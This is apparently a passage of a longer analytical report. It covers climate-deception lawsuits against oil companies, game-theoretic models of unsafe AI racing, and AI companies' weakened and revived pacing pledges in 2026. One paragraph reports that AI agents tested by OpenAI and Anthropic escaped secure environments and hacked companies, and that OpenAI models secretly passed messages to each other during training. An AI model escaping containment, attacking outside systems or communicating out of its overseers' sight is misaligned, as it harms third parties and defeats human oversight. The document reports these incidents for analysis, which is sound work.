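Nine US states and dozens of local governments have sued energy companies for damages from climate change, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Review of Boulder Case Could Shape the Future of Climate*. Many of them accuse the companies of deceiving the public. A trial could reveal new documents and force both sides to argue about what the alleged deception caused, but by early December 2026 the main rulings were still about whether state courts may hear these cases.

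The most important case began in 2018, when the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued Exxon and Suncor. The companies deny wrongdoing and argue that the suit would interfere with federal regulation of emissions, according to Reuters' *US Supreme Court to hear Exxon and Suncor bid to toss Boulder's* (2026). Colorado's Supreme Court let the suit proceed in May 2025, and the companies appealed to the US Supreme Court, which heard arguments on 5 October 2026. Justice Samuel Alito did not take part, so the court could split 4–4, which would leave the Colorado ruling in place, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit*. The justices could also decide that the appeal came too early. Kusnetz (2026) notes in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* that their ruling may determine whether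 more than two dozen similar claims go ahead.

Lower courts have disagreed. Judges have dismissed suits by Annapolis, Charleston and the state of New Jersey. On 2 November 2026, an Oregon judge denied all but one of more than 20 requests to dismiss a suit by Multnomah County (2026), which seeks over $51 billion from oil companies and trade associations. The county says their deception contributed to harms such as the 2021 heatwave, in which 69 people died there. According to Capital Chronicle's *Oregon judge allows Multnomah County climate lawsuit against fossil fuel giants*, the judge reasoned that the county wants damages for deception, not for pollution itself. The companies have also asked for dismissal under a state law that protects free speech.

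The federal government has sided with the companies. The Trump administration backed the appeal in the Boulder case, and on 4 December the Federal Trade Commission supported BP, Chevron, Exxon Mobil and Shell in a suit brought by the District of Columbia. In the commission's view, the suit targets corporate "puffery" and other conduct that does not amount to deception (Lotshaw 2026, *FTC Backs Oil Cos. Against DC Climate Deception Suit*).

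These rulings are little evidence of whether the companies lied, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case generally assumes that the allegations are true. In 2019, a New York judge tried the narrower question of whether ExxonMobil had misled investors about the cost of future climate rules, and ExxonMobil won. In Multnomah County, a jury would also have to consider how much of the heatwave's damage the alleged deception caused. That is even harder to calculate than what Meng and Rode attempted, because it requires connecting advertisements to fuel sales, fuel sales to emissions, and emissions to a single week of weather.

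### Delay elsewhere

American oil companies' campaigns to cast doubt on climate science can't explain delay everywhere. China's carbon dioxide emissions more than doubled between 2000 and 2010 as it used cheap coal to industrialise, and the companies' advertisements in *The New York Times* had little influence on that. Germany's government accepted climate science and still let a new coal plant open in 2020. If delay is common even where such campaigns were weak, they are not necessary for it.

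Obstruction also takes other forms. *Climate obstruction across the Global South* (2025), another chapter of the global assessment, identifies organisations in poorer countries that work to undermine climate laws. American obstruction may also have affected other countries. Meng argues that negotiators built the Paris Agreement around voluntary pledges partly so that the United States could join without a binding climate law at home. If the Waxman–Markey bill had passed, negotiators might have been able to ask for more. This is plausible, but China and India also resisted binding targets, so a stricter agreement would have needed more than a change in American law.

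### BP, Exxon and the profit motive

In 2021 Greenpeace published a secretly filmed interview in which an ExxonMobil lobbyist, Keith McCoy, said the company had fought some of the science and had been looking out for its shareholders. ExxonMobil's chief executive said McCoy's comments did not represent the company's position. If McCoy was right, the conduct was deliberate and the motive was profit. Whether incentives are enough to explain it then depends on whether other companies with the same motive behaved the same way.

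Not all oil companies promoted doubt about climate science. In May 1997 BP's chief executive, John Browne, said in a speech at Stanford University that the time to consider climate policy had come, even though the science was not yet conclusive. BP had already left the Global Climate Coalition. That same year, Mobil ran nine advertisements casting doubt on climate science, and Exxon's head, Lee Raymond, publicly questioned whether the Earth was warming. BP's position did not stop it from taking over the American oil company Amoco in 1998 and remaining one of the largest oil companies in the world. Competition therefore did not force Exxon and Mobil to promote doubt.

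The two companies faced different political conditions, since BP was based in London, where voters and ministers were more favourable to climate policy. Raymond retired from Exxon at the end of 2005, and in 2009 his successor, Rex Tillerson, endorsed a carbon tax, which suggests that the person in charge made some difference. But Tillerson was still stressing uncertainty about the causes of climate change in 2013, according to Supran and colleagues, and he called climate models "not competent".

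BP's break with the rest of the industry was also limited. In 2007 it joined a group of businesses and environmental organisations that supported a cap on US emissions, but it left in February 2010, while the Senate was still considering one. It remained a member of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association, which campaigned against the Waxman–Markey bill. Oil companies also had different stakes in that bill. Contrary Magazine lists Chevron among the companies that investors expected to gain from it and Marathon Oil among those they expected to lose.

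The companies differed far less in how much oil they tried to sell. In 2020 BP promised to cut its oil and gas production by 40% by 2030. It reduced the target to 25% in 2023 and abandoned it in 2025, after its shares had lagged behind those of its rivals and an activist investor had bought a large stake. BP had lost little by admitting that fossil fuels warm the planet, but its shareholders would not accept the cost of producing less of them. The profit motive explains why BP and Exxon both kept producing oil, but it is a weaker explanation for why Exxon and Mobil paid to make the public doubt the science after BP had accepted it.

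## Does competition make unsafe AI development rational?

Competition is also the usual explanation for risky AI development. The argument is that a less careful rival will overtake any developer that slows down to make its systems safe. Economists and philosophers have built formal models to work out when this is true. Their answers differ, mostly because they make different assumptions about how bad a disaster would be and whether one developer's restraint would make it less likely.

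### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions take time, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score finishes first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

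A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 minus its *enmity* towards the rival. Enmity ranges from 0, for a team that doesn't care who wins, to 1, for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1. Each team's capability is somewhere between 0 and 1, and neither team knows its own or the other's. Both start with a safety level of 0.9. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by one percentage point. Winning instead of losing is worth 0.9, so the higher chance of winning adds 0.009 to the team's expected payoff. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now slightly less safe, which subtracts 0.005. The cut is worthwhile, and the other team has the same incentive. Both keep cutting until their safety level reaches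 0.5, where a further cut would add only 0.005 and subtract the same amount. The chance of disaster is then 50%.

At an enmity of 0.5, winning is worth half as much, so neither team gains by cutting safety. More teams make the race more dangerous. With five teams, each would win only a fifth of the time anyway, so each has less to lose by cutting safety, and the chance of disaster rises to 80% at an enmity of 1 and 60% at an enmity of 0.5. The race is safer when skill matters more than risk-taking. If capabilities ranged from 0 to 2, even two bitter enemies would take full precautions.

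The result also depends on what the teams know.

| What the two teams know | Chance of disaster at enmity 1 | Chance of disaster at enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak has little hope of winning unless it takes risks. When both capabilities are public, the leader also takes risks if its rival is close behind. If the leader is 0.2 ahead and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The rival could win only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, and winning that way would be worth almost 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5, also 0.2, so the rival has no reason to cut its safety that far. If the leader were any more careful, the rival would cut its own safety and win.

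In this model, a disaster is never worse than the victory of a hated rival. That makes recklessness easier to justify than it would be for a team that thinks extinction is much worse than coming second. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) goes further by leaving disaster out of each country's score, which is its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people.) Both countries therefore cut safety to the minimum. This describes governments that ignore the danger, rather than governments that weigh it and race anyway.

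Companies also have to divide limited money and staff between speed and safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this choice. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and a catastrophe becomes more likely once AGI arrives.

### When pacing pays

*Pacing* means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for it in September 2026. Later that month, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examined when two firms that care only about profit would pace without government intervention.

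In their model, each firm can develop at any speed from 0, a pause, to 1, an all-out race, and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold marks the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, and it advances at a constant speed *g*, which is less than 1. The firms face no danger while both are at or below the threshold. Once either is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or the rate at which disasters strike, may grow as the leading firm gets further above the threshold. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

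Suppose α is 15% a year, β is 10% and *g* is 0.4. If both firms race, their profits grow by 5% a year, the difference between α and β. If both pace along the safety threshold, profits grow at 0.4 times that rate, or 2%, without any risk. Racing therefore adds three percentage points of growth a year, which is worth having only if the hazard is below 3% a year. In general, mutual pacing pays at least as well as mutual racing when

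effective hazard ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

Here that is 0.6 × 0.05, or 3% a year. The *effective hazard* is the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the threshold worth as much as the actual race, in which the danger may grow. If the firms discount future profits at 10% a year, their expected profits are now worth these multiples of one year's current profit.

| Effective hazard per year | Value to each firm if both race | Value to each firm if both pace |
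|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 12.5 |
| 3% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 6% | 9.1 | 12.5 |
| 12% | 5.9 | 12.5 |

When the hazard is below 3% a year, both firms earn more by racing, so they do not have a collective action problem with each other. The people at risk are mostly outside the firms. A hazard of 2% a year adds up to an 18% chance of disaster over ten years, and the firms would accept that risk even if each completely trusted the other. They would slow down only if someone imposed a penalty or if they cared about more than their own profits.

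### What the firms would choose

Even if both firms would do better by pacing, they may not pace. Fudenberg and Koh looked for equilibria in strategies that depend only on the two firms' current positions and the safety threshold.

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting mutual pacing is not.
- If it is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
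- If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is still an equilibrium but all-out racing is not.

The lower cutoff is the same 3% as in the comparison of payoffs, because a firm at the threshold can guarantee itself at least the value of a mutual race by racing. The upper cutoff is 0.6 × 0.15, or 9%. Between 3% and 9%, the firms are in something like a stag hunt, where both prefer pacing together but neither can bring it about alone.

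The upper cutoff is higher because slowing down alone costs a firm more than slowing down together with its rival. If a firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races slows to the speed of safety research, its profits grow nine percentage points a year more slowly. It avoids the hazard only until the rival catches up, so slowing down is worthwhile only if the hazard is above 9%. If the rival slowed too, the leader would also avoid losing six points a year to the rival's progress, so its net loss would be only three points a year.

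Even a small loss from slowing down can keep a race going. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader races throughout because slowing down until its rival catches up would leave it about 1.5% worse off.

Pacing also has to begin early enough. A leader far above the safety threshold would have to pause for a long time while safety caught up, and its existing systems would remain dangerous during the pause, so it might prefer to keep racing. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* were 0.8 instead of 0.4, the 3% cutoff would fall to 1% and the 9% cutoff to 3%.

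### Hidden capabilities

AI companies often have more capable systems internally than they have released. In an extension of the model, each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay. A firm could then pretend to pace while racing in secret, and build a lead before its rival responded. With a one-year delay and *g* at 0.4, the lead would equal 0.6 years of progress at full speed. The rival could start racing once it found out but could not close the gap.

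With the same numbers as before, and a hazard that is constant above the threshold, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough.

| Hazard per year above the threshold | Longest delay at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| Below 3% | None |
| 3.5% | 1.1 years |
| 4% | 2.2 years |
| 5% | 4.6 years |
| 9% or more | Any delay |

The delay matters most when the hazard is just high enough to make pacing worthwhile. These figures may be too generous, because the model assumes that a firm earns nothing from a hidden system before deploying it. A real company could use the system to speed up its own research.

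Firms may therefore benefit from letting outsiders watch their internal work. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators based inside the companies, such as staff of the nonprofit METR, could shorten the delay.

Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about information because the teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot respond to each other afterwards. Learning that a rival is close gives a team a reason to take risks, and nobody can use the information to enforce restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep watching each other, so a firm that races openly can expect its rival to race too. Publishing who is ahead could therefore make a race more dangerous if there is no agreement to slow down, but help sustain an agreement that already exists. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledged that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and therefore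 to reach an agreement.

### Four situations for two countries

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) applied game theory to a moratorium on superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in virtually all economically relevant work. In their model, two countries each choose either to race or to pause and make their systems as safe as possible. A country that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A catastrophe gives both countries a payoff of −*C*. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and, in the harshest version of the model, the loser gets 0.

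If the countries are equally capable and both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one pauses and uncertainty about the technology is low (σ = 0.1 in the model), the other's chance rises to 82%. A country can then expect these payoffs.

| Cost of catastrophe (*C*) | Rival pauses: pause or race | Rival races: pause or race | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 or 0.57 | 0.06 or 0.28 | Preemption |
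| 3 | 0.50 or 0.33 | −0.19 or −0.03 | Trust |
| 10 | 0.50 or −0.53 | −1.04 or −1.08 | Safe Harmony |

At a cost of 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and at 3 it is a stag hunt. At 10, each country pauses whatever the other does. The game changes from one type to the next at costs of about 1.6 and 8.9. If the loser of a safe race kept 30% of the benefit, these thresholds would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9, so a smaller prize for winning makes a pause easier to sustain.

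The fourth situation, Subversion, arises when one country is well ahead. Suppose *C* is 3 and the leader would win 88% of races in which both countries took the same precautions. The leader pauses whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard's chance of winning is 12% if it pauses too and 38% if it races, so it races. Getting far ahead may therefore not be enough for a country to make AI safe, because a large lead can make its rival more reckless even though it makes the leader more careful.

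The model shows only that a moratorium could be in both countries' interests. Roussel and colleagues based the 15% on surveys in which AI researchers estimated the chance of an extremely bad outcome. Those surveyed did not estimate how much of that danger a moratorium would remove, but in the model it removes all of it. Two members of the team work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The model also treats each country as a single decision-maker, although a president facing an election may have different interests from the country as a whole.

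### The "suicide region"

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argued that a worse catastrophe would not make rivals more careful, because a country suffers the catastrophe whether it or its rival causes it.

Suppose AGI is worth 40 to the country that deploys it first and nothing to the other. Deploying it costs 10 and has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe in which each country loses 200. A country that deploys first can expect 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 200 − 10, or −18. If its rival deploys first, it can expect −40. It is therefore 22 better off deploying first than letting its rival do so, even though it expects a loss either way. If each country would lose 400 in a catastrophe instead, both results fall by 40 and the difference is still 22.

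| Outcome | Catastrophe costs 200 | Catastrophe costs 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | −18 | −58 |
| Rival deploys first | −40 | −80 |
| Nobody deploys | 0 | 0 |

Tan calls the range of AGI values at which countries deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". When the harm from a catastrophe is set at 200, the region runs from 12.5 to 62.5. When the harm is set at 400, the upper limit rises to 112.5. Countries therefore act against their own interests in more cases when the catastrophe is worse.

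Tan's comparison uses only the first two rows of the table. He assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will deploy if the country waits. If the rival might also wait, a worse catastrophe does deter the country from deploying first. In the example, deploying first is better only if the rival has a more than 45% chance of deploying. If the loss from the catastrophe is 400, that chance has to be more than 72.5%.

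Tan recognises that the starting point matters, and contrasts his model with one by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, in which countries choose whether to race in the first place. In that model, cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. A disaster also harms all the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but they slow down when the hazard is high. A leader that slows down there makes everyone safer for a while because its rival needs time to catch up, whereas a country that waits in Tan's model changes only who deploys.

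Companies can end up in a similar position. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues identify a critical market size above which firms race to build AGI even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them.

Tan's argument becomes more worrying when each side thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a country believes that its AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 200, deploying first has an extra benefit of 0.1 × 200, or 20, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". That is more than the deployment cost of 10, so the country would deploy first even if AGI had no other value. Both countries can believe this about each other, and the more they fear a catastrophe, the faster they will race. Tan attributes this reasoning to the leaders of several AI companies, who have justified joining the race by saying that their rivals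 are less safe.

His proposed remedies change the payoffs. A country or company could put up a deposit that it would forfeit if it deployed AGI without independent safety certification. To remove the suicide region completely, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe, which no one could pay. A smaller deposit would still discourage some deployments. Rivals could also agree in advance to share the benefits. In the first example, guaranteeing the loser about 44% of them would be enough.

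Tan also expects verification to have mixed effects. A leader that could verify its rival was years from AGI would be able to spend more time on safety, but a laggard that learned the leader was about to finish might deploy an unsafe system first. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with an agreement to share the benefits.

### An experimental race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people, recruited online, who played a race game in 172 pairs. The game derives from a model in *To regulate or not* (2019), in which teams that skip precautions develop faster and take a larger share of the market.

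Each player represented a company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the company forward one step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also paid more in each round, whatever the rival did. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. When it ended, the company in front won 100 points, worth £2, or the two shared the prize if they were level. But a winner could lose all its earnings in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the share of the player's choices that were unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

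| Maximum risk | Average earnings if both always play safe | Average earnings if both always play unsafe | Unsafe choices after the first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 56% |

At a maximum risk of 10%, two reckless players earned slightly more on average than two careful ones. At 90%, two reckless players lost almost all their earnings, but players still made unsafe choices more than half the time.

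Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main predictions that players would make more safe choices at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that players who were generally more willing to take risks, as measured by a choice of gambles, would make more unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players did make more unsafe choices in the 10% version, which was added later. But 69% of the players in that version were from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% version, and the difference in choices was no longer statistically significant after controlling for nationality and other characteristics.

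The other findings are exploratory, because the researchers chose those analyses after seeing these results. The clearest finding is that players copied each other. The odds of an unsafe choice were roughly twice as high if the rival had made one in the previous round. Another analysis, which allowed for lasting differences between pairs, found a smaller effect that narrowly missed statistical significance. Players who began with an unsafe choice were also somewhat more likely to make unsafe choices later.

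The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, the one behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Players who had just chosen unsafe development while their rival chose safe development were, if anything, more likely to choose unsafe development again if they were further ahead.

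The experiment also can't show that competition caused the unsafe choices, because every player had a rival and no one developed the technology alone for comparison. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so the experiment did not test whether people would risk a disaster that harms everyone. The experiment does suggest that when people can see each other's moves, unsafe choices may spread as easily as safe ones.

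*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had AI language models play the same game and found that their strategies were more extreme than people's. The behavior of human players may therefore be a poor guide to a race in which AI systems make some of the decisions.

### How much depends on beliefs

The forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* lets readers enter their own estimate of the chance of doom into a model of the race. This estimate strongly affects the results of the other models too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, with the numbers used above, two firms will race if they believe the hazard is 2% a year. At 5% they may or may not race, and at 10% all-out racing is no longer an equilibrium.

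These are pessimistic beliefs by most standards. A hazard of 3% a year means about a one in four chance of disaster within ten years. A 10% chance of disaster over a decade of racing means a hazard of only about 1% a year. Two firms that believed the hazard was that low and cared only about profit would race, and they would not be mistaken about their own interests. They would accept a greater hazard if racing made profits grow even faster compared with pacing.

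A government that counts its citizens' lives has more reason to stop. In Roussel and colleagues' model, an evenly matched country that believes racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe will pause alongside its rival if the catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If it believes the risk is 1.5%, and racing gives the same advantage in speed, the catastrophe has to be about 25 times as bad. A government that fears extinction might well think a catastrophe would be that bad, while one that expects a serious but temporary crisis would race.

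Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried. They point to the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at a summit in Britain in 2023, and to the government safety institutes that followed. But signing a declaration requires little of a government, and other evidence suggests the opposite. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because it is outside their experience. They quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

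Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American government that acts on Tan's assumption could start a race that it believes is already under way.

Competition alone therefore does not make unsafe development rational. Two companies with the same profits and the same rivals could reasonably make different choices if one thought the hazard was 1% a year and the other thought it was 10%. These beliefs are inputs to the models, although a company that profits from racing has a reason to prefer the lower estimate. The models can still help check whether a company's actions match its stated estimate. In the example, a developer with a small lead that puts the hazard above 9% a year should slow down at least briefly, even if its rivals keep racing. If it keeps racing too, it may not believe its own estimate, or it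 may think its rivals would be more dangerous in the lead.

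## Have AI companies acted as the race models predict?

Race models based on the prisoner's dilemma predict that a cautious company will cut safety whatever its rivals do, while those based on the stag hunt predict that it will offer to slow down if they will too. A company has little reason to slow down alone in either game, although in Fudenberg and Koh's model the leading company may do so briefly if the danger is high enough. Until the summer of 2026, the leading AI companies mostly behaved as these models predict. Since then, their executives have called for a slowdown, and Anthropic says it has delayed its next model without waiting for anyone else.

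### Promises that depend on rivals

In September 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a safety policy of conditional promises. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, the company would adopt stricter safeguards, and it would pause development if it could not put them in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

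In April 2025 OpenAI added an exception to its framework, saying it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the exception.

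Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 80 and a rival releases a dangerous system with safeguards that score 40. If OpenAI only had to keep its safeguards better than its rival's, it could drop to 41, and the least careful company would in effect set the standard for everyone. The promise not to increase overall risk should prevent that drop, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had kept the promise.

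Anthropic removed its pause commitment on 24 February 2026. The new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributed the change to "a collective action problem". Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company now separates the safeguards it plans to adopt regardless of what its rivals do from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. It promises to follow the stricter ones when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July, and it kept the appendix on competitors.

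Besides competition, Anthropic (2026) cited difficulties that it would have faced even without rivals. It said that it had found its own thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. The company also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, and said that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible without help from governments.

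Anthropic dropped the promise because it expected careless rivals to move ahead if it paused, though it acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen". Semafor quotes an executive who said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The promise had never been fully binding, since Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments.

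A company in a prisoner's dilemma has no reason to offer to match its rivals' safeguards, except for show, so Anthropic's conditional promise fits a stag hunt better. But such a promise requires no sacrifice until the condition is met. In June 2026 Anthropic called for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development of the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. By Fudan University's summary, the company reasoned that a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less, so leading laboratories in several countries should stop together and let others verify that they have. The blog Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will".

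### The July 2026 review

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their systems approached specified dangers. Some had made those pledges depend on what competitors did.

For the Future of Life Institute's review, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents, news reports and a survey of the companies. The institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got more than a D+ for its preparations to prevent an existential catastrophe.

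The grades are judgements, and the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the experts share the institute's concerns and that four companies did not answer the survey. One of them, Mistral, told Axios that the method penalises developers who publish their models for others to modify. The finding about pause pledges depends less on the reviewers' opinions, since anyone can compare old and new versions of a published policy.

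Incentives are a natural explanation when four competitors weaken the same kind of promise. But the wide range of grades suggests that competition left them some choice. Anthropic and xAI compete in the same country for many of the same customers, but the reviewers ranked Anthropic first and xAI seventh.

### The summer of 2026

By then the US government had begun to delay some releases itself. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim) reports that in June the government told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet, because of concerns about its use in cyberattacks. It had restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for similar reasons. Because the government imposed these delays, they are weak evidence of what the companies would have chosen. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes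 new models from two of its competitors that month.

Also in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure environments and hacked into companies. OpenAI's models had also been able to leave messages for one another for months during training. The blogger Zvi writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI discovered this only after the attack.

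In the same month, AI company employees issued a public letter calling for preparations to slow development if necessary. They did not call for a slowdown itself, and the letter committed no company to anything. But AI companies compete for researchers, who can leave. In early September, one researcher resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned about the threat to humanity.

### The September endorsements

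On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve AI models (Amodei, 2026). He proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access whether or not its rivals did.

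Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, describes the responses over the next nine hours. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that pacing was needed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Musk nor Altman fully endorsed Amodei's plan.

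Altman did adopt part of it by promising to let evaluators into OpenAI. He also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) quotes his view that progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be" because safety measures "have significant costs".

Google mainly contributed proposals. In June it called for audits of advanced models under government oversight. In a July essay, Hassabis proposed an American standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that the essay had led to talks between Google, OpenAI and Anthropic before the alarm in September.

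David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that their statements were a bid for regulatory capture or "an election-season psyop".

### Anthropic's delay

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had taken several steps alone. The company had delayed *pretraining* its next model, the first and usually longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making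 later models more capable.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, the delay would use up about half of that lead. He put the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6–12 months in most cases, and six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that.

Critics doubt that Anthropic gave up so much by delaying. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see pretraining begin, and that the company alone will decide when its security is good enough. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay and two more models on 9 November, so the delay had not yet held back any product. A commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) forum post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*,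 asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one group of models and moved its computers to a later stage of training, as it would have done anyway.

Another commenter there, Roger Dearnaley, considers Anthropic's actions a sacrifice. He points out that the company has also moved a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. He argues that Anthropic's refusal to stop altogether is rational if it believes AI has an 80% chance of going well in its own hands and a 60% chance in a rival's. This is the reasoning behind Tan's "saviour premium".

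Some outside evidence suggests that the delay is real. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic said in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had recently decided to delay pretraining by more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties, so even this critic believes that Anthropic rescheduled something.

The weights are Anthropic's most valuable property, so even a company that cared only about profit might have found part of the delay worthwhile to protect them from theft.

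An earlier delay may have set Anthropic back further. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". By his account, this delay began in the same month that Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause.

The companies' steps differ in how much outsiders can verify and how much they have cost.

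| Step | What outsiders can check | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|
| Executives' support for pacing | Their public statements | None |
| Withholding Mythos | Anthropic announced the model in April but called it too dangerous for the public | Up to four months' delay and part of a lead |
| Admitting evaluators | The evaluators' reports, after redactions | Staff time and some loss of secrecy |
| Delaying pretraining | The disclosure in the prospectus, but not the dates | At least six weeks by Anthropic's account, with no product yet late |
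| 14-day wait | No outside check announced | Up to two weeks of research on each frontier model |

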